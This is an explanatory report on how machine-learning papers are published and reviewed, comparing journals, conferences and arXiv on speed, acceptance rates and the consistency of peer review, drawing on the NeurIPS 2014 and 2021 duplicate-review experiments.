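# Peer review and preprints in machine learning: speed, quality and access for outsiders

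## How machine-learning papers reach readers

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds systems which learn from data instead of following rules written by programmers. Researchers in the field publish in journals, at conferences, on a website called arXiv, and on blogs and online forums. Journals and conferences use peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper and an editor or chair accepts or rejects it based on their reports. Papers can appear on arXiv and blogs without peer review. A preprint is a paper made public before peer review or without it.

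A single example paper can illustrate every route. Suppose a doctoral student and her adviser have found a new way to train neural networks. Their paper has nine pages of text, some experiments in which the new method beats the old ones, and a long appendix that proves a theorem about why.

### The journal

The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) charges neither authors nor readers, and its procedure is fairly typical of a journal. An author can submit on any day of the year by uploading a PDF and a cover letter that suggests three to five reviewers and three to five action editors (researchers who each handle a share of the journal's papers). According to JMLR's guidance for authors, the editor-in-chief first scans the paper and rejects it without review if it falls clearly below the journal's standards or outside its scope, which is known as desk rejection. Otherwise, an action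 editor takes over and can still reject the paper with one short review. If the action editor doesn't reject it, three reviewers write detailed technical reports.

JMLR asks its reviewers what the goals of the research are, whether the description would let others replicate the work, and how the authors evaluated it. The action editor then decides, and can do so before all three reports arrive if two are conclusive or if one careful report recommends rejection. An accepted paper may still need small changes, which usually only the action editor checks. If a paper needs major changes, the action editor rejects it, sometimes with permission to resubmit, though the new version may also be rejected.

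The Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR) counts appendices as part of the paper and handles papers of up to 35 pages in the ordinary way, so reviewers receive a proof in an appendix as part of the article. They decide whether to check it line by line or rerun an experiment. Authors can't know in advance when they will hear back. JMLR warns of longer waits for papers that arrive during the review period of a major conference, presumably because the same people are reviewing there.

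### The conference

Conferences set fixed deadlines for submissions. For its 2027 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's leading conferences, set a deadline of 11 September 2026 for abstracts and 16 September for full papers, with no edits afterwards, however small. The main text can be up to nine pages long. Reviewing is double-blind, which means that reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names. ICLR rejects without review any submission that reveals who wrote it.

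Reviewers bid on the abstracts they would like to handle, and the student's paper goes to three or four of them. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR collected 76,139 reviews on 19,525 submissions, an average of just under four each. Under the 2027 timetable, reviews come out on 29 October, and authors have until 11 November to answer them and upload a revised paper. The reviewers then discuss the paper privately with the area chair, the senior researcher who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Authors hear the result on 9 December, twelve weeks after the submission deadline.

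The middle steps of this sequence vary by conference. At the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, 2026), the area chair writes a provisional verdict before the authors reply, so that the authors know which objections matter. The authors can answer each review in at most 10,000 characters but cannot change the paper itself. They then discuss the paper with the reviewers and area chair, who afterwards hold a second discussion that the authors cannot see. If the paper is accepted, someone must attend to present it, or the organisers may revoke the acceptance.

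The NeurIPS review form asks reviewers to grade a paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, to give an overall score from 1 to 6, and to rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. A confidence score of 3, "fairly confident", means the reviewer did not check the mathematics carefully. Yang (2025), in *Paper Copilot*, put the average confidence at NeurIPS between 3.5 and 3.6 in each year from 2022 to 2024. If the form's wording was the same in those years, the average was about halfway between "fairly confident" and the next score up, "confident, but not absolutely certain".

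The student's theorem is less likely to be checked than this suggests, because its proof is in the appendix, and ICLR, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) don't require reviewers to read appendices. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study of how reviewers use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and write text, reproduces ICML's 2026 rules. Several reviewers look for errors in the main text over some weeks, but there may be no one looking for errors in the appendix. Reviewers can also run the submitted code, but they don't have to.

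Conferences also judge whether a paper is significant. ICLR's organisers, explaining their newest submission rules, defined significance as whether a finding is new, unexpected and important. They described judging correctness as mostly objective, though often very laborious, and judging significance as entirely subjective. A correct paper can therefore be rejected because four reviewers found it insignificant, and it can then be submitted to another conference.

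### Why the conference is the last stop

In most sciences, researchers give talks at conferences and publish the finished paper in a journal later. In computer science, conferences review and publish full papers, and this is usually the final publication. *Beyond Journals* (2026), an article on research evaluation in Hungary, cites a German Research Foundation report that found computer science to be the only field where conferences play this central part. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American computing departments, recommends that universities take this into account when evaluating staff. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) ranks conference publication equal to or above journal publication, and mentions acceptance rates below 20% as a sign of how competitive it is. The big machine-learning conferences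 are somewhat less selective. In 2026, ICLR accepted 27.4% of its submissions and ICML 26.6%.

The standard justification for publishing at conferences rather than in journals is speed. David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman made this case in CRA's *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a 1999 memo that put the wait at seven months for a conference paper and one to two years for a journal article. They also counted four or five evaluations per conference paper, against two or three per journal article, and conceded that conference authors have less space and little time to polish. These figures come from a 1994 report on experimental computer science, so they describe one part of the discipline at a time when papers appeared in printed volumes.

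Speed can't fully explain the field's reliance on conferences, because genetics was also young and fast-moving and stayed with journals, as Bouma-Sims (2021) points out in an undergraduate history thesis, *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road*. Bouma-Sims examined old proceedings and interviewed eight American professors who had earned their doctorates in 1980 or 1985. The professors remembered conferences as already important when they started, and researchers were using proceedings for permanent, final publication as early as 1952. This conflicts with the usual account, in which conferences took over in the 1980s, either because word processors made proceedings cheap to print, which none of the professors mentioned, or because journals could not absorb the growing number of papers. Bouma-Sims concludes that the cause was path dependence: a small field with many industrial researchers,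 who cared little for journal credit, got used to conferences, and by the time the field grew rapidly, nobody had much reason to switch.

Eight interviews is a small sample, and "path dependence" is a nearly circular explanation for why the habit lasted. But the 1952 date doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and it is hard to reconcile with the printing story. Four of the eight interviewees said that, ideally, they would keep conferences for preliminary results and publish the final version in a journal.

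The habit of publishing at conferences now sustains itself. *Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science* (2018), by Jinseok Kim, found that computer scientists usually publish first in conferences and go on to publish more conference papers than journal articles. The habit also changes what acceptance means. *Viewpoint* (2011), by Joseph Halpern and David Parkes, distinguishes two services that journals perform in other fields, certifying that a paper is competent and publicising the work. In computer science, selective conferences do the certifying as well. ICLR's organisers listed the purposes of their reviewing as sorting signal from noise, improving papers, lending credibility in the eyes of non-experts, and helping institutions allocate jobs and money. They did not list speed, the old argument for conferences, probably because arXiv already makes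 papers available quickly.

### arXiv, blogs and forums

The student creates an arXiv account and uploads her paper. If it is her first in that subject area, she may need an endorsement from an established arXiv author, though a university email address often spares newcomers this step. The paper then goes through a series of automated and human checks, according to *Submission Status*, an arXiv help page. Volunteer experts, called moderators, look at whether the submission is on topic, of an accepted type and structured like scholarly work. They can decline it, but they do not referee it or send comments, and no one has to read the proof.

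Unless something delays it, a paper appears on the fixed schedule set out in *Availability of submissions*. Papers that arrive by 14:00 US Eastern time on a Tuesday go public at 20:00 that evening. No papers are announced on Fridays or Saturdays, so the wait ranges from six hours to a little over three days. Once public, a paper stays on the record permanently, though its authors can post corrected versions.

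Blog posts go through no checks before publication. Any checking happens afterwards, in the comments or on another blog, if at all. Forum moderators set their own conditions for posting. Researchers use blogs and forums for arguments that would be unusual in a conference paper. For instance, Rieck questioned the field's reviewing habits in *Open Peer Review Considered Harmful?*, published on a personal website. Some researchers who publish on forums are also turning to journals. Those who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) have long published on the Alignment Forum, where the post *the alignment journal organization personnel and scope* introduces the editorial board of a journal for that research.

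### TMLR and the public reviews

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a sister journal of JMLR that opened in 2022, has no deadlines or acceptance quota, but like a conference it uses double-blind review, prefers short papers and tries to be quick. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, an action editor is assigned within a week and either rejects the paper or finds at least three reviewers. Reviewers have two weeks for a paper of up to twelve pages, and the authors can revise as often as they like during the discussion. TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a target of about nine weeks for a final decision but does not guarantee it.

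The bigger difference is in what counts as a good paper. Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, a paper needs accurate and convincing evidence for its claims, and clearly communicated findings that would interest some of the journal's readers. Reviewers aren't allowed to reject a paper because its method isn't novel or fails to set a record on some benchmark. If the student's evidence is thin, she can run more experiments or claim less. Editors recognize importance separately by awarding certificates to accepted papers, and one of these opens a way to present the work at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. TMLR doesn't take expanded versions of conference papers, so the student would submit there instead of to a conference. JMLR does take them if they add something substantial.

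TMLR and the large conferences run their reviewing on OpenReview, a web platform that has worked with publishers and conferences since 2013. Code for Science and Society's *Welcome and Congratulations to OpenReview!* describes it as a way for them to try different degrees of openness. ICLR shows reviews to everyone during the discussion, lets any logged-in reader comment under their own name, and at the end reveals who wrote each submission, including the rejected ones. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers afterwards and lets rejected authors decide whether to release theirs. In early 2025 Yang listed ICML among the conferences that never released reviews, but Kim and colleagues report that by 2026 it was releasing those of accepted papers. TMLR makes a paper and its reviews public during the process and keeps rejected papers online, anonymous unless the authors choose otherwise.

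Public reviews show readers the objections to a paper, which a journal's notice of acceptance does not. They also let people with no official role check the process. *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* is a blog post in which zrobertson466920 audited 4,865 TMLR submissions from the public record. The risk is that information the platform has to keep secret will leak. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the identities of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed, and the organisers froze the discussion, restored the scores from before the authors replied, and gave every paper a new area chair.

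### Preprint and conference

Researchers can post a preprint and also submit the paper for peer review. NeurIPS, ICLR, JMLR and TMLR all accept papers that are already on arXiv, and ICLR lets authors post there during review. This puts some strain on double-blind review because the preprint carries their names, so NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for it. Researchers usually finish a paper for a conference deadline, put it on arXiv around the same time, perhaps write a blog post to draw attention to it, and wait for the reviews. If the paper is rejected, they submit it to the next conference and leave the preprint up. For those whose papers keep being rejected, the main alternative is to rely on the preprint alone.

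The routes are hard to compare because they overlap. Many arXiv preprints are conference papers, or will be within a year, so a mistake in a preprint may be one that reviewers also missed. The comparison here covers which route is faster, which one sorts good work from bad, and which one admits outsiders. Outsiders are authors who have no research institution or come from another field, and who know neither the reviewers nor the conventions.

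Outsiders complain that reviewers reward formalism (the notation, theorems and technical phrasing the field expects) over substance. They add that a paper written by an LLM, which can produce formalism on request, may score better than one they wrote themselves.

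## Speed and volume: what the records show

A paper can be public on arXiv within days, while a peer review decision takes about three months at best and more than six at JMLR. The evidence comes from timetables, submission counts and decision dates, which organisers publish or anyone can collect from OpenReview. These records don't measure whether papers that come out sooner are better or whether anyone reads them.

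### How long each route takes

A conference's timetable shows the wait. For a journal, the usual summary is the median, the wait that half of the papers exceed. *Retrospectives from 20 Years of JMLR* (Pedregosa, Maharaj and colleagues, 2022) gives the median for JMLR, and *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) gives it for TMLR, with NeurIPS for comparison.

| Route | What the clock measures | Wait |
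|---|---|---|
| arXiv | submission to public paper, on schedule | 6 hours to just over 3 days |
| ICLR 2027 | paper deadline to decision | 84 days |
| TMLR 2024, up to 12 pages | submission to decision | median 97 days |
| TMLR 2024, longer papers | submission to decision | median 113 days |
| NeurIPS 2024 | submission to decision | 126 days |
| JMLR 2021 | submission to first reviews | median 187 days |

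The arXiv row is for a paper that moderators pass without trouble, which became a less safe assumption in 2026. Gault (2026) reported in October that arXiv's moderators were struggling to keep up with submissions, and Gooding (2026) wrote that low-quality AI-generated papers were delaying good ones. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, Boboris (2026) counted almost 9,000 support tickets from September's submissions, more than one for every five papers. The ticket count doesn't measure delay, so it is unclear how much longer the average paper now waits.

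The JMLR row is the least certain. Cho and colleagues put the same delay at over 200 days, also for 2021, and neither figure is recent. The row also differs from the others because JMLR authors get their reviews together with the editor's decision, so the 187 days include no discussion with reviewers and no resubmission. But JMLR papers tend to be much longer than conference papers, and long papers take longer to review at TMLR too.

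TMLR promotes itself as fast, and by these numbers it is a month faster than NeurIPS but two weeks slower than ICLR. The comparison leaves out the wait for a conference deadline. If the big conferences' deadlines fell four months apart, a paper finished on a random day would wait two months on average for the next one, which would make ICLR much slower than TMLR. Authors mostly don't notice this wait because they plan their work around the deadline and spend the time on more experiments. TMLR also closes at times, and took no new submissions from 2 December 2025 to 5 January 2026.

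Reviewing takes up only a small part of the wait for a conference decision. NeurIPS opened its 2026 review period on 29 May and gave reviewers four weeks, until 25 June. Late reviews and the area chairs' provisional verdicts took until 22 July, when authors saw their reviews. Replies and discussion ran to 10 August, and the area chairs had another week to write up their recommendations. Decisions went out on 24 September, more than five weeks later and 118 days after reviewing began. Those last weeks are spent at least partly on making decisions consistent. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* describes how the chairs went through papers whose scores and recommendations disagreed, and looked for a consensus between the area chair and a more senior one.

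At TMLR, delays occur both before and after the reviews come in. Cho and colleagues estimated that a paper would take 60 to 70 days if everyone met every deadline, but the median for short papers was 97 days, six more than in 2023. They suspected the cause was difficulty finding responsive reviewers. The audit by zrobertson466920 measured the time from the third review to the editor's decision. TMLR's instructions allow five weeks for this, but the median was 45 days, and 82.5% of papers took longer than five weeks. The true median is probably a little higher, because 571 papers with three reviews had no decision yet, and the slowest papers are over-represented among them.

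The audit also comes closest to testing whether slower review is more careful. TMLR rejected 26.9% of the papers it decided 15 to 35 days after the third review and 30.5% of those that took 75 to 100 days, a difference small enough to be due to chance. zrobertson466920 concluded that the extra time only adds delay. That may be right, but rejection rates are a weak test, because a long discussion could improve a paper that TMLR would have accepted anyway.

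### How many papers

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and, according to Kim and colleagues, 24,661 in 2026. That is nearly four times as many, or a doubling every nineteen months. Of the 2026 submissions, 743 were position papers, which argue for a view about the field, and the rest were ordinary research papers. NeurIPS submissions grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. ICLR 2026 was the smallest of the three, with 19,525 submissions.

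Submissions to other AI conferences are also growing. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about double the previous year's number.

arXiv's totals cover physics, mathematics and other sciences as well as machine learning. Boboris gives 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. So the first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Machine learning and its neighbours probably account for more than their share of the second: Avasthi (2026), in a post criticising arXiv's response to the flood, says that submissions to its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over those same two years.

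On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting how many papers each author may submit. It received a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The headline is accurate but a bit misleading, because October has one more day than September and the daily rate rose about 1%, from roughly 1,345 papers to 1,360. One month is too little to judge the limit by, but after two years in which the total doubled, a 1% rise looks more like a pause than continued growth.

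The effect of this volume depends on whether the publication route has a fixed decision date. JMLR doesn't have one, and the growing load there led to delays. Its submissions took eight years to double from 2004, but only two from 2018. The average action editor handled 4.5 submissions in 2010 and 11.7 in 2020, and the median wait for reviews rose steadily.

A conference can't let its queue of submissions grow, because it has booked a venue. The NeurIPS chairs said they could not let authors answer new objections from area chairs, because doing so fairly would add weeks to the timeline and derail the planning. Instead, conferences change who does the reviewing. NeurIPS 2025 had 20,518 reviewers, about 95 for every 100 submissions, and recruited many first-time area chairs from people who had nominated themselves. ICML 2026 had 17,886 reviewers, 73 for every 100 submissions, and got some of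 them by requiring qualified authors to review. Conference review has stayed at three or four months, but the NeurIPS 2025 chairs acknowledged that growth makes reviewing noisier.

### What an acceptance rate counts

ICLR reports a 27.4% acceptance rate for 2026, which is 5,355 accepted papers divided by all 19,525 submissions. The organisers desk-rejected 779 submissions, and authors withdrew another 5,042. Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, 38.9% were accepted. These three groups add up to 59 more than the total, presumably because some papers fall into two of them. The organisers describe the 27.4% as the rate among papers that received decisions, but the figure is correct only for all submissions.

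Many authors withdraw because their reviews are bad and rejection looks certain, so leaving out withdrawn papers overstates a new submission's chances. The 27.4% rate, which includes them, is therefore more useful to a researcher deciding whether to submit. The 38.9% rate applies to papers that reach the decision stage.

TMLR's acceptance rate depends just as much on which submissions are counted. In 2024 it was 69% excluding withdrawals and desk rejections, and 51% including them. On a like-for-like basis, TMLR's rate is less than twice ICLR's, at 51% against 27.4% or 69% against 38.9%. Comparing TMLR's 69% with ICLR's 27.4% would wrongly make it look two and a half times as high. ICML's 26.6% is based on all submissions, with rejected and withdrawn papers in one group, so it is comparable with ICLR's 27.4%. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, or 24.5% of its valid submissions.

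Even acceptance rates calculated from "valid" submissions depend on which papers count as valid. AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers and had 22,977 left after removing those that broke its rules on anonymity, length and so on. An acceptance rate calculated on the smaller number would be about a quarter higher.

JMLR's acceptance rate fell from 33% in 2007 to 17%, although the journal has no quota. Pedregosa and colleagues attribute this to a constant striving for quality while submissions grew. The counts fit that explanation, but they would look the same if the standard for acceptance had not changed and the average submission had got worse.

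### How long until someone accepts it

Suppose the student's paper has a 27% chance of acceptance at every conference. The deadlines are four months apart and each decision takes four months, so a rejection arrives just in time for the next deadline. She then needs 1/0.27 ≈ 3.7 rounds on average, or about 15 months. She has a 47% chance of an acceptance within eight months and a 61% chance within a year, but a 15% chance of still having none after two years.

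NeurIPS sent out its 2026 decisions on 24 September, eight days after ICLR's deadline for full papers. Conferences don't allow a paper to be under review in two places at once, so an author whose paper was at NeurIPS had to withdraw it before hearing the result or miss ICLR. Reviews had been out since 22 July, so authors with poor scores had a good reason to withdraw. This probably explains some of the withdrawals in the statistics.

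The bigger problem with the example is that it gives every paper the same chance of acceptance. A strong paper has a better chance than a weak one at each submission, and a rejection is evidence that a paper is weak. In the model from *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), each paper has its own fixed quality, which reviewers see with some random error. The conference accepts the paper if its reviews suggest a quality above some bar. After each rejection, the author chooses between resubmitting and a guaranteed alternative, such as leaving the paper on arXiv.

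The sure thing is worth 1 to the author and an acceptance is worth $V$. Every round of delay multiplies the value of either by $\eta$, a number below 1 that measures patience. In the simplest version, authors know how good their papers are, so a rejection tells them nothing new, and whoever submits once will keep submitting until accepted. If the paper's chance per round is $P$, then the expected value of persisting is

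$$\frac{VP}{1-\eta(1-P)}$$

and this exceeds 1 whenever $P > (1-\eta)/(V-\eta)$. One of the settings that Zhang and colleagues use for illustration has an acceptance worth five times the sure thing ($V = 5$) and a loss of 30% of the value per round ($\eta = 0.7$). The cut-off is then 0.3/4.3, or about 7%. It pays an author to keep submitting a paper that has one chance in fourteen each time, even though at four months a round that means nearly five years on average.

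This produces what they call the resubmission paradox. Every submitted paper gets in eventually, yet the conference may reject most of them in any one round. The effective bar is also lower than the official one, because authors resubmit weak papers until they draw lucky reviews. In the illustration above, with one review per paper and normally distributed errors, the conference accepts papers whose quality is about one and a half standard deviations of reviewer error below the official bar. A conference therefore has to set its official bar above the standard it wants.

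In the model, the average wait is still 15 months, however much the papers differ. The long-run acceptance rate is the number of new papers per round divided by the number of submissions those papers generate before they are accepted. The average number of rounds per paper is therefore one divided by the acceptance rate, as long as authors never give up and the flow of new papers is steady. Differences between papers change how the waiting is divided among them.

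Suppose half of all new papers have a 70% chance of acceptance each round and the other half have a one-in-six chance. The overall acceptance rate is still 27% and the mean wait is still 15 months, but the stronger half wait under six months on average and the weaker half wait two years. The weaker half make up four fifths of submissions, because they are resubmitted more often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why reviewers so often feel that everything they receive is borderline.

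The same example shows why the rounds aren't independent. A new paper of unknown type has a 43% chance at its first conference, well above the 27% acceptance rate. Each rejection makes it more likely that the paper is one of the weaker ones, so its chance drops to 31% at the second conference and 23% at the third. After several rejections, a paper's chance is likely to be lower than the published rate.

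Submission totals overstate how much new work there is because they count resubmitted papers more than once. NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026, which took submissions one after another, received 65,761 in total and accepted 17,197. If authors resubmitted every rejected paper until it was accepted and the field were not growing, those submissions would represent about 17,000 new papers. The true number must be higher, since some authors give up and the field is growing fast, but it is still noticeably below 65,761.

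A low acceptance rate also does not prove that a conference is strict. When a conference raises its bar, some researchers with weaker papers stop submitting, which removes the papers that would have been rejected most often. In the model, the acceptance rate then falls if paper quality follows a normal distribution, but it can rise if there are many outstanding papers far above the rest.

The model assumes that papers never improve and that authors know exactly how good their work is. Real authors are less certain, and they may fix a proof that reviewers criticised, which raises their odds after a rejection. Zhang and colleagues simulated authors who are unsure of their papers' quality and learn from reviews. They found that the conference then gets a clearly worse trade-off between the quality of its programme and the amount of reviewing, because fewer authors hold back weak papers.

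Much of this depends on reviewer error. Zhang and colleagues estimated that error from the public scores at ICLR 2020 and 2021, when the conference was much smaller. In their model, using the 2020 scores and three reviews per paper, replacing half of the reviewers' scores with random ones widened the gap between the official and the actual bar from 0.17 to 0.30 on the model's quality scale. They also found that asking for more than three reviews per paper rarely helped, while better reviews often helped a lot.

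## Trials inside the conferences: how reliable is review?

The most direct way to measure reviewer error is to send the same paper to two separate groups of reviewers and compare their decisions. NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021, and both times the second group rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Conferences have also run randomised trials, assigning papers or reviewers to groups by lot to test a change to the reviewing process. These trials are good evidence of how a change affects scores and decisions, but much weaker evidence of whether reviewers are right, because there are no known correct decisions to compare theirs with.

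### Two committees for the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test as programme chairs of NeurIPS 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two committees judge each one. They split the reviewers between the committees at random but divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered the field. Authors answered both sets of reviews, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. Four papers dropped out, and the committees disagreed on 43 of the remaining 166, or 25.9%. Before seeing the results, Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%, while the median guess on a public forecasting site was around 30%.

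The chairs of NeurIPS 2021 repeated the test on a larger scale. They copied a random 10% of submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, none of whom knew about the experiment. In 2014 the area chairs had known which papers were duplicates. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) covers the 882 papers still under consideration when authors first saw their reviews. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%.

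If each committee accepted a fraction $a$ of the papers at random, they would disagree on a fraction $2a(1-a)$, which is 35.1% at the 2021 committees' average acceptance rate of 22.7%. The real committees were therefore about a third of the way from this chance level to perfect agreement.

| | 2014 | 2021 | 2021, without withdrawn papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 | 764 |
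| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 | 462 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% | 26.6% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| The same, expected by chance | 75% | 77% | 74% |

The more famous 2021 result is that, of the 401 acceptances the two committees made between them, the other committee rejected 203, or 50.6%. The 23.0% figure counts the same disagreements as a share of all the papers both committees reviewed. The percentage is higher for acceptances because most submissions fail, and two committees can agree on many rejections while having quite different ideas about what to accept.

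Huang (2026) notes in *The Review Lottery* that the figure 50.6% appears in both years' results with opposite meanings. In 2014 it was the share of accepted papers that the other committee also accepted, and in 2021 it was the share that the other committee rejected. The 2014 figure is rough because it comes from only 87 acceptances. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept between 38% and 64% of accepted papers.

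The last column of the table accounts for the 118 duplicated papers that authors withdrew in 2021 after seeing their reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues counted these as agreement. Huang leaves them out, which raises the disagreement to 26.6%. This is probably the fairer comparison with 2014, when papers that did not finish the process were not counted. On that basis, the disagreement rates in the two experiments were almost the same, although annual submissions had grown more than fivefold in between.

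Uneven replies from authors could have exaggerated the disagreement in the 2021 experiment, but they can't explain much of it. Some authors focused on answering the reviews of whichever copy had the better scores, and in 50 cases they answered only that copy's reviews. The duplicated papers also did worse than the rest, with 22.7% of copies accepted against 25.8% of papers outside the experiment. However, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575 before any author had replied, and 0.586 at the end (1 would mean that the scores rose and fell exactly together, and 0 that they were unrelated).

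Nobody has run a third experiment of this kind, so evidence about recent years is indirect. Huang, an independent researcher, fitted a statistical model to the public scores from ICLR 2017 to 2025 to separate each paper's quality from its reviewers' noise, then used it to simulate two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend over the nine years. The same method gave 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, where the actual rate was 26.6%, so the ICLR figures are likely to be too low as well. With the number of reviewers held at two, disagreement rose by about 0.6 percentage points a year, but about two thirds of that rise came from the growing number of authors who withdraw. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that NeurIPS reviewing became noisier between 2014 and 2021, although machine-learning researchers often complain that it has as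 the conference has grown. The ICLR data don't establish that reviewing has become noisier at ICLR either.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score at NeurIPS 2014 as a sum of three parts:

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

Here $f_i$ is the part of paper $i$'s score that all reviewers would share, $b_j$ is reviewer $j$'s general leniency or harshness, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. A fit to about 6,000 scores gave the three parts variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Leniency accounts for little of the variance, and the chairs can correct for it. The rest is split about equally between shared judgement and personal opinion.

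That estimate may overstate how reliable reviewers are. Averaging three reviewers' scores partly cancels out their individual opinions, so under this model the average scores from two committees of three should have a correlation of about $1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3)$, or 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model because they compare it with 0.50, which is the model's correlation between two single reviewers. Their simulation of the whole process also gave a higher figure than the experiment for the share of accepted papers that a second committee would accept, 63% instead of about 50%, though the small sample could explain that difference.

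One possible reason is that reviewers read each other's reviews of a paper and adjust their scores before the process ends, which makes individual opinions look like shared judgement. Huang calculates from the 2021 experiment, in which the committees did not know each other's views, that only about a quarter to a third of the variation in a single reviewer's scores reflects differences between papers.

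### The middling papers

Defenders of peer review reply that committees disagree mostly about middling papers. They argue that committees reliably accept the best work and reject the worst, and that it does little harm if luck decides the rest.

Borderline papers account for between about a third and a half of the split decisions in 2021. Area chairs could mark a recommendation as one that the conference could move up or down a category. If these near misses count as agreement, the disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed the other committee's reviews to the area chairs and senior area chairs of the 203 split papers, and got answers about 99 of them. In 48% of the answers, the respondent considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement, in 45% the respondent stood by the original decision, and in 7% the respondent thought the other committee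 had been right.

The 2021 NeurIPS results suggest that strong papers are at risk too, not only middling ones. NeurIPS selects some accepted papers for talks, and the two committees nominated 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for this. Only three papers were on both lists. Of the 54 nominations, 26 (48%) were for papers that the other committee rejected outright, compared with 177 of 347 ordinary acceptances (51%).

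The numbers are small, and area chairs choose talks partly for their interest to a broad audience. The other committee accepted all six papers that one committee nominated for the most prestigious kind of talk. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts, and those papers don't seem borderline.

ICLR's public records also suggest that a paper's chances can depend on which reviewers it gets, whatever its average score. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) grouped papers from 2017 to 2025 by average score. ICLR accepted 32.7% of those averaging between 5 and 6 out of 10, where luck should matter most. But among papers averaging above 6, the rejected ones had more widely spread scores than the accepted ones, which suggests that a single hostile review can get a paper rejected even if the other reviewers liked it. Among papers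 averaging below 5, the pattern reversed, and disagreement among reviewers helped.

Review is most consistent for weak papers. At NeurIPS 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other, or 18% if withdrawn papers are excluded. If NeurIPS rejects a paper, the odds are therefore about five to one that a second committee would have rejected it too. The 2021 chairs concluded that a stricter conference would be more arbitrary, because it would have to choose among the papers on which committees agree least. They estimated that accepting about a third of submissions instead of a quarter would have left agreement about as far above chance as before.

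### Agreement and correctness

Two committees can agree on a paper and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that accept papers based on their number of references. The committees' decisions would be perfectly consistent but useless. Cortes and Lawrence also argue that if reviewers are bound to make mistakes, inconsistent mistakes are better than consistent ones, which would shut out the same kind of paper every time.

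The NeurIPS experiments measure how much luck affects a decision, but they cannot detect a bias that all reviewers share, which matters for the outsiders' complaint. If every reviewer marked down papers written in an unfamiliar style, both committees would reject those papers, and the shared prejudice would look like reliability.

Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years later to test whether reviewers' scores predicted anything outside the conference. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between scores and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, 427 of them published elsewhere, and found a correlation of 0.22. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers could identify poor papers but not good ones.

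The gap between the correlations for accepted papers (0.05) and rejected papers (0.22) is partly an artefact. Accepted papers all have high scores, and this narrow range weakens the correlation. The rejected papers are also a selected group, since nearly half of them could not be found. Citations measure attention, which depends on topic and fashion as well as quality. Even so, among accepted papers, a higher score was no sign of more citations later.

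Two other scores predicted citations better for accepted papers. Reviewers at the time also judged whether a paper might have a major impact, and this judgment had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. Their confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that clear papers also attract more citations.

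Because citations don't show whether a theorem is true, researchers can plant an error in a paper to test whether reviewers notice it. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw. At that rate (1.3%), a paper with four independent reviewers would have about a 5% chance that any of them noticed. The rate probably doesn't apply generally, since this flaw may have been unusually hard to spot, and Kim and colleagues give no details of it. But even if the true rate were several times higher, most reviews would miss a comparable error.

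The 2021 experiment gives limited evidence of real errors in review. In four cases, one committee accepted a paper in which the other had found what the chairs considered a fatal flaw. Some area chairs also described incorrect proofs or close earlier work that only one committee had noticed. Duplicate review can't reveal mistakes both committees missed, some of which surface later in published papers.

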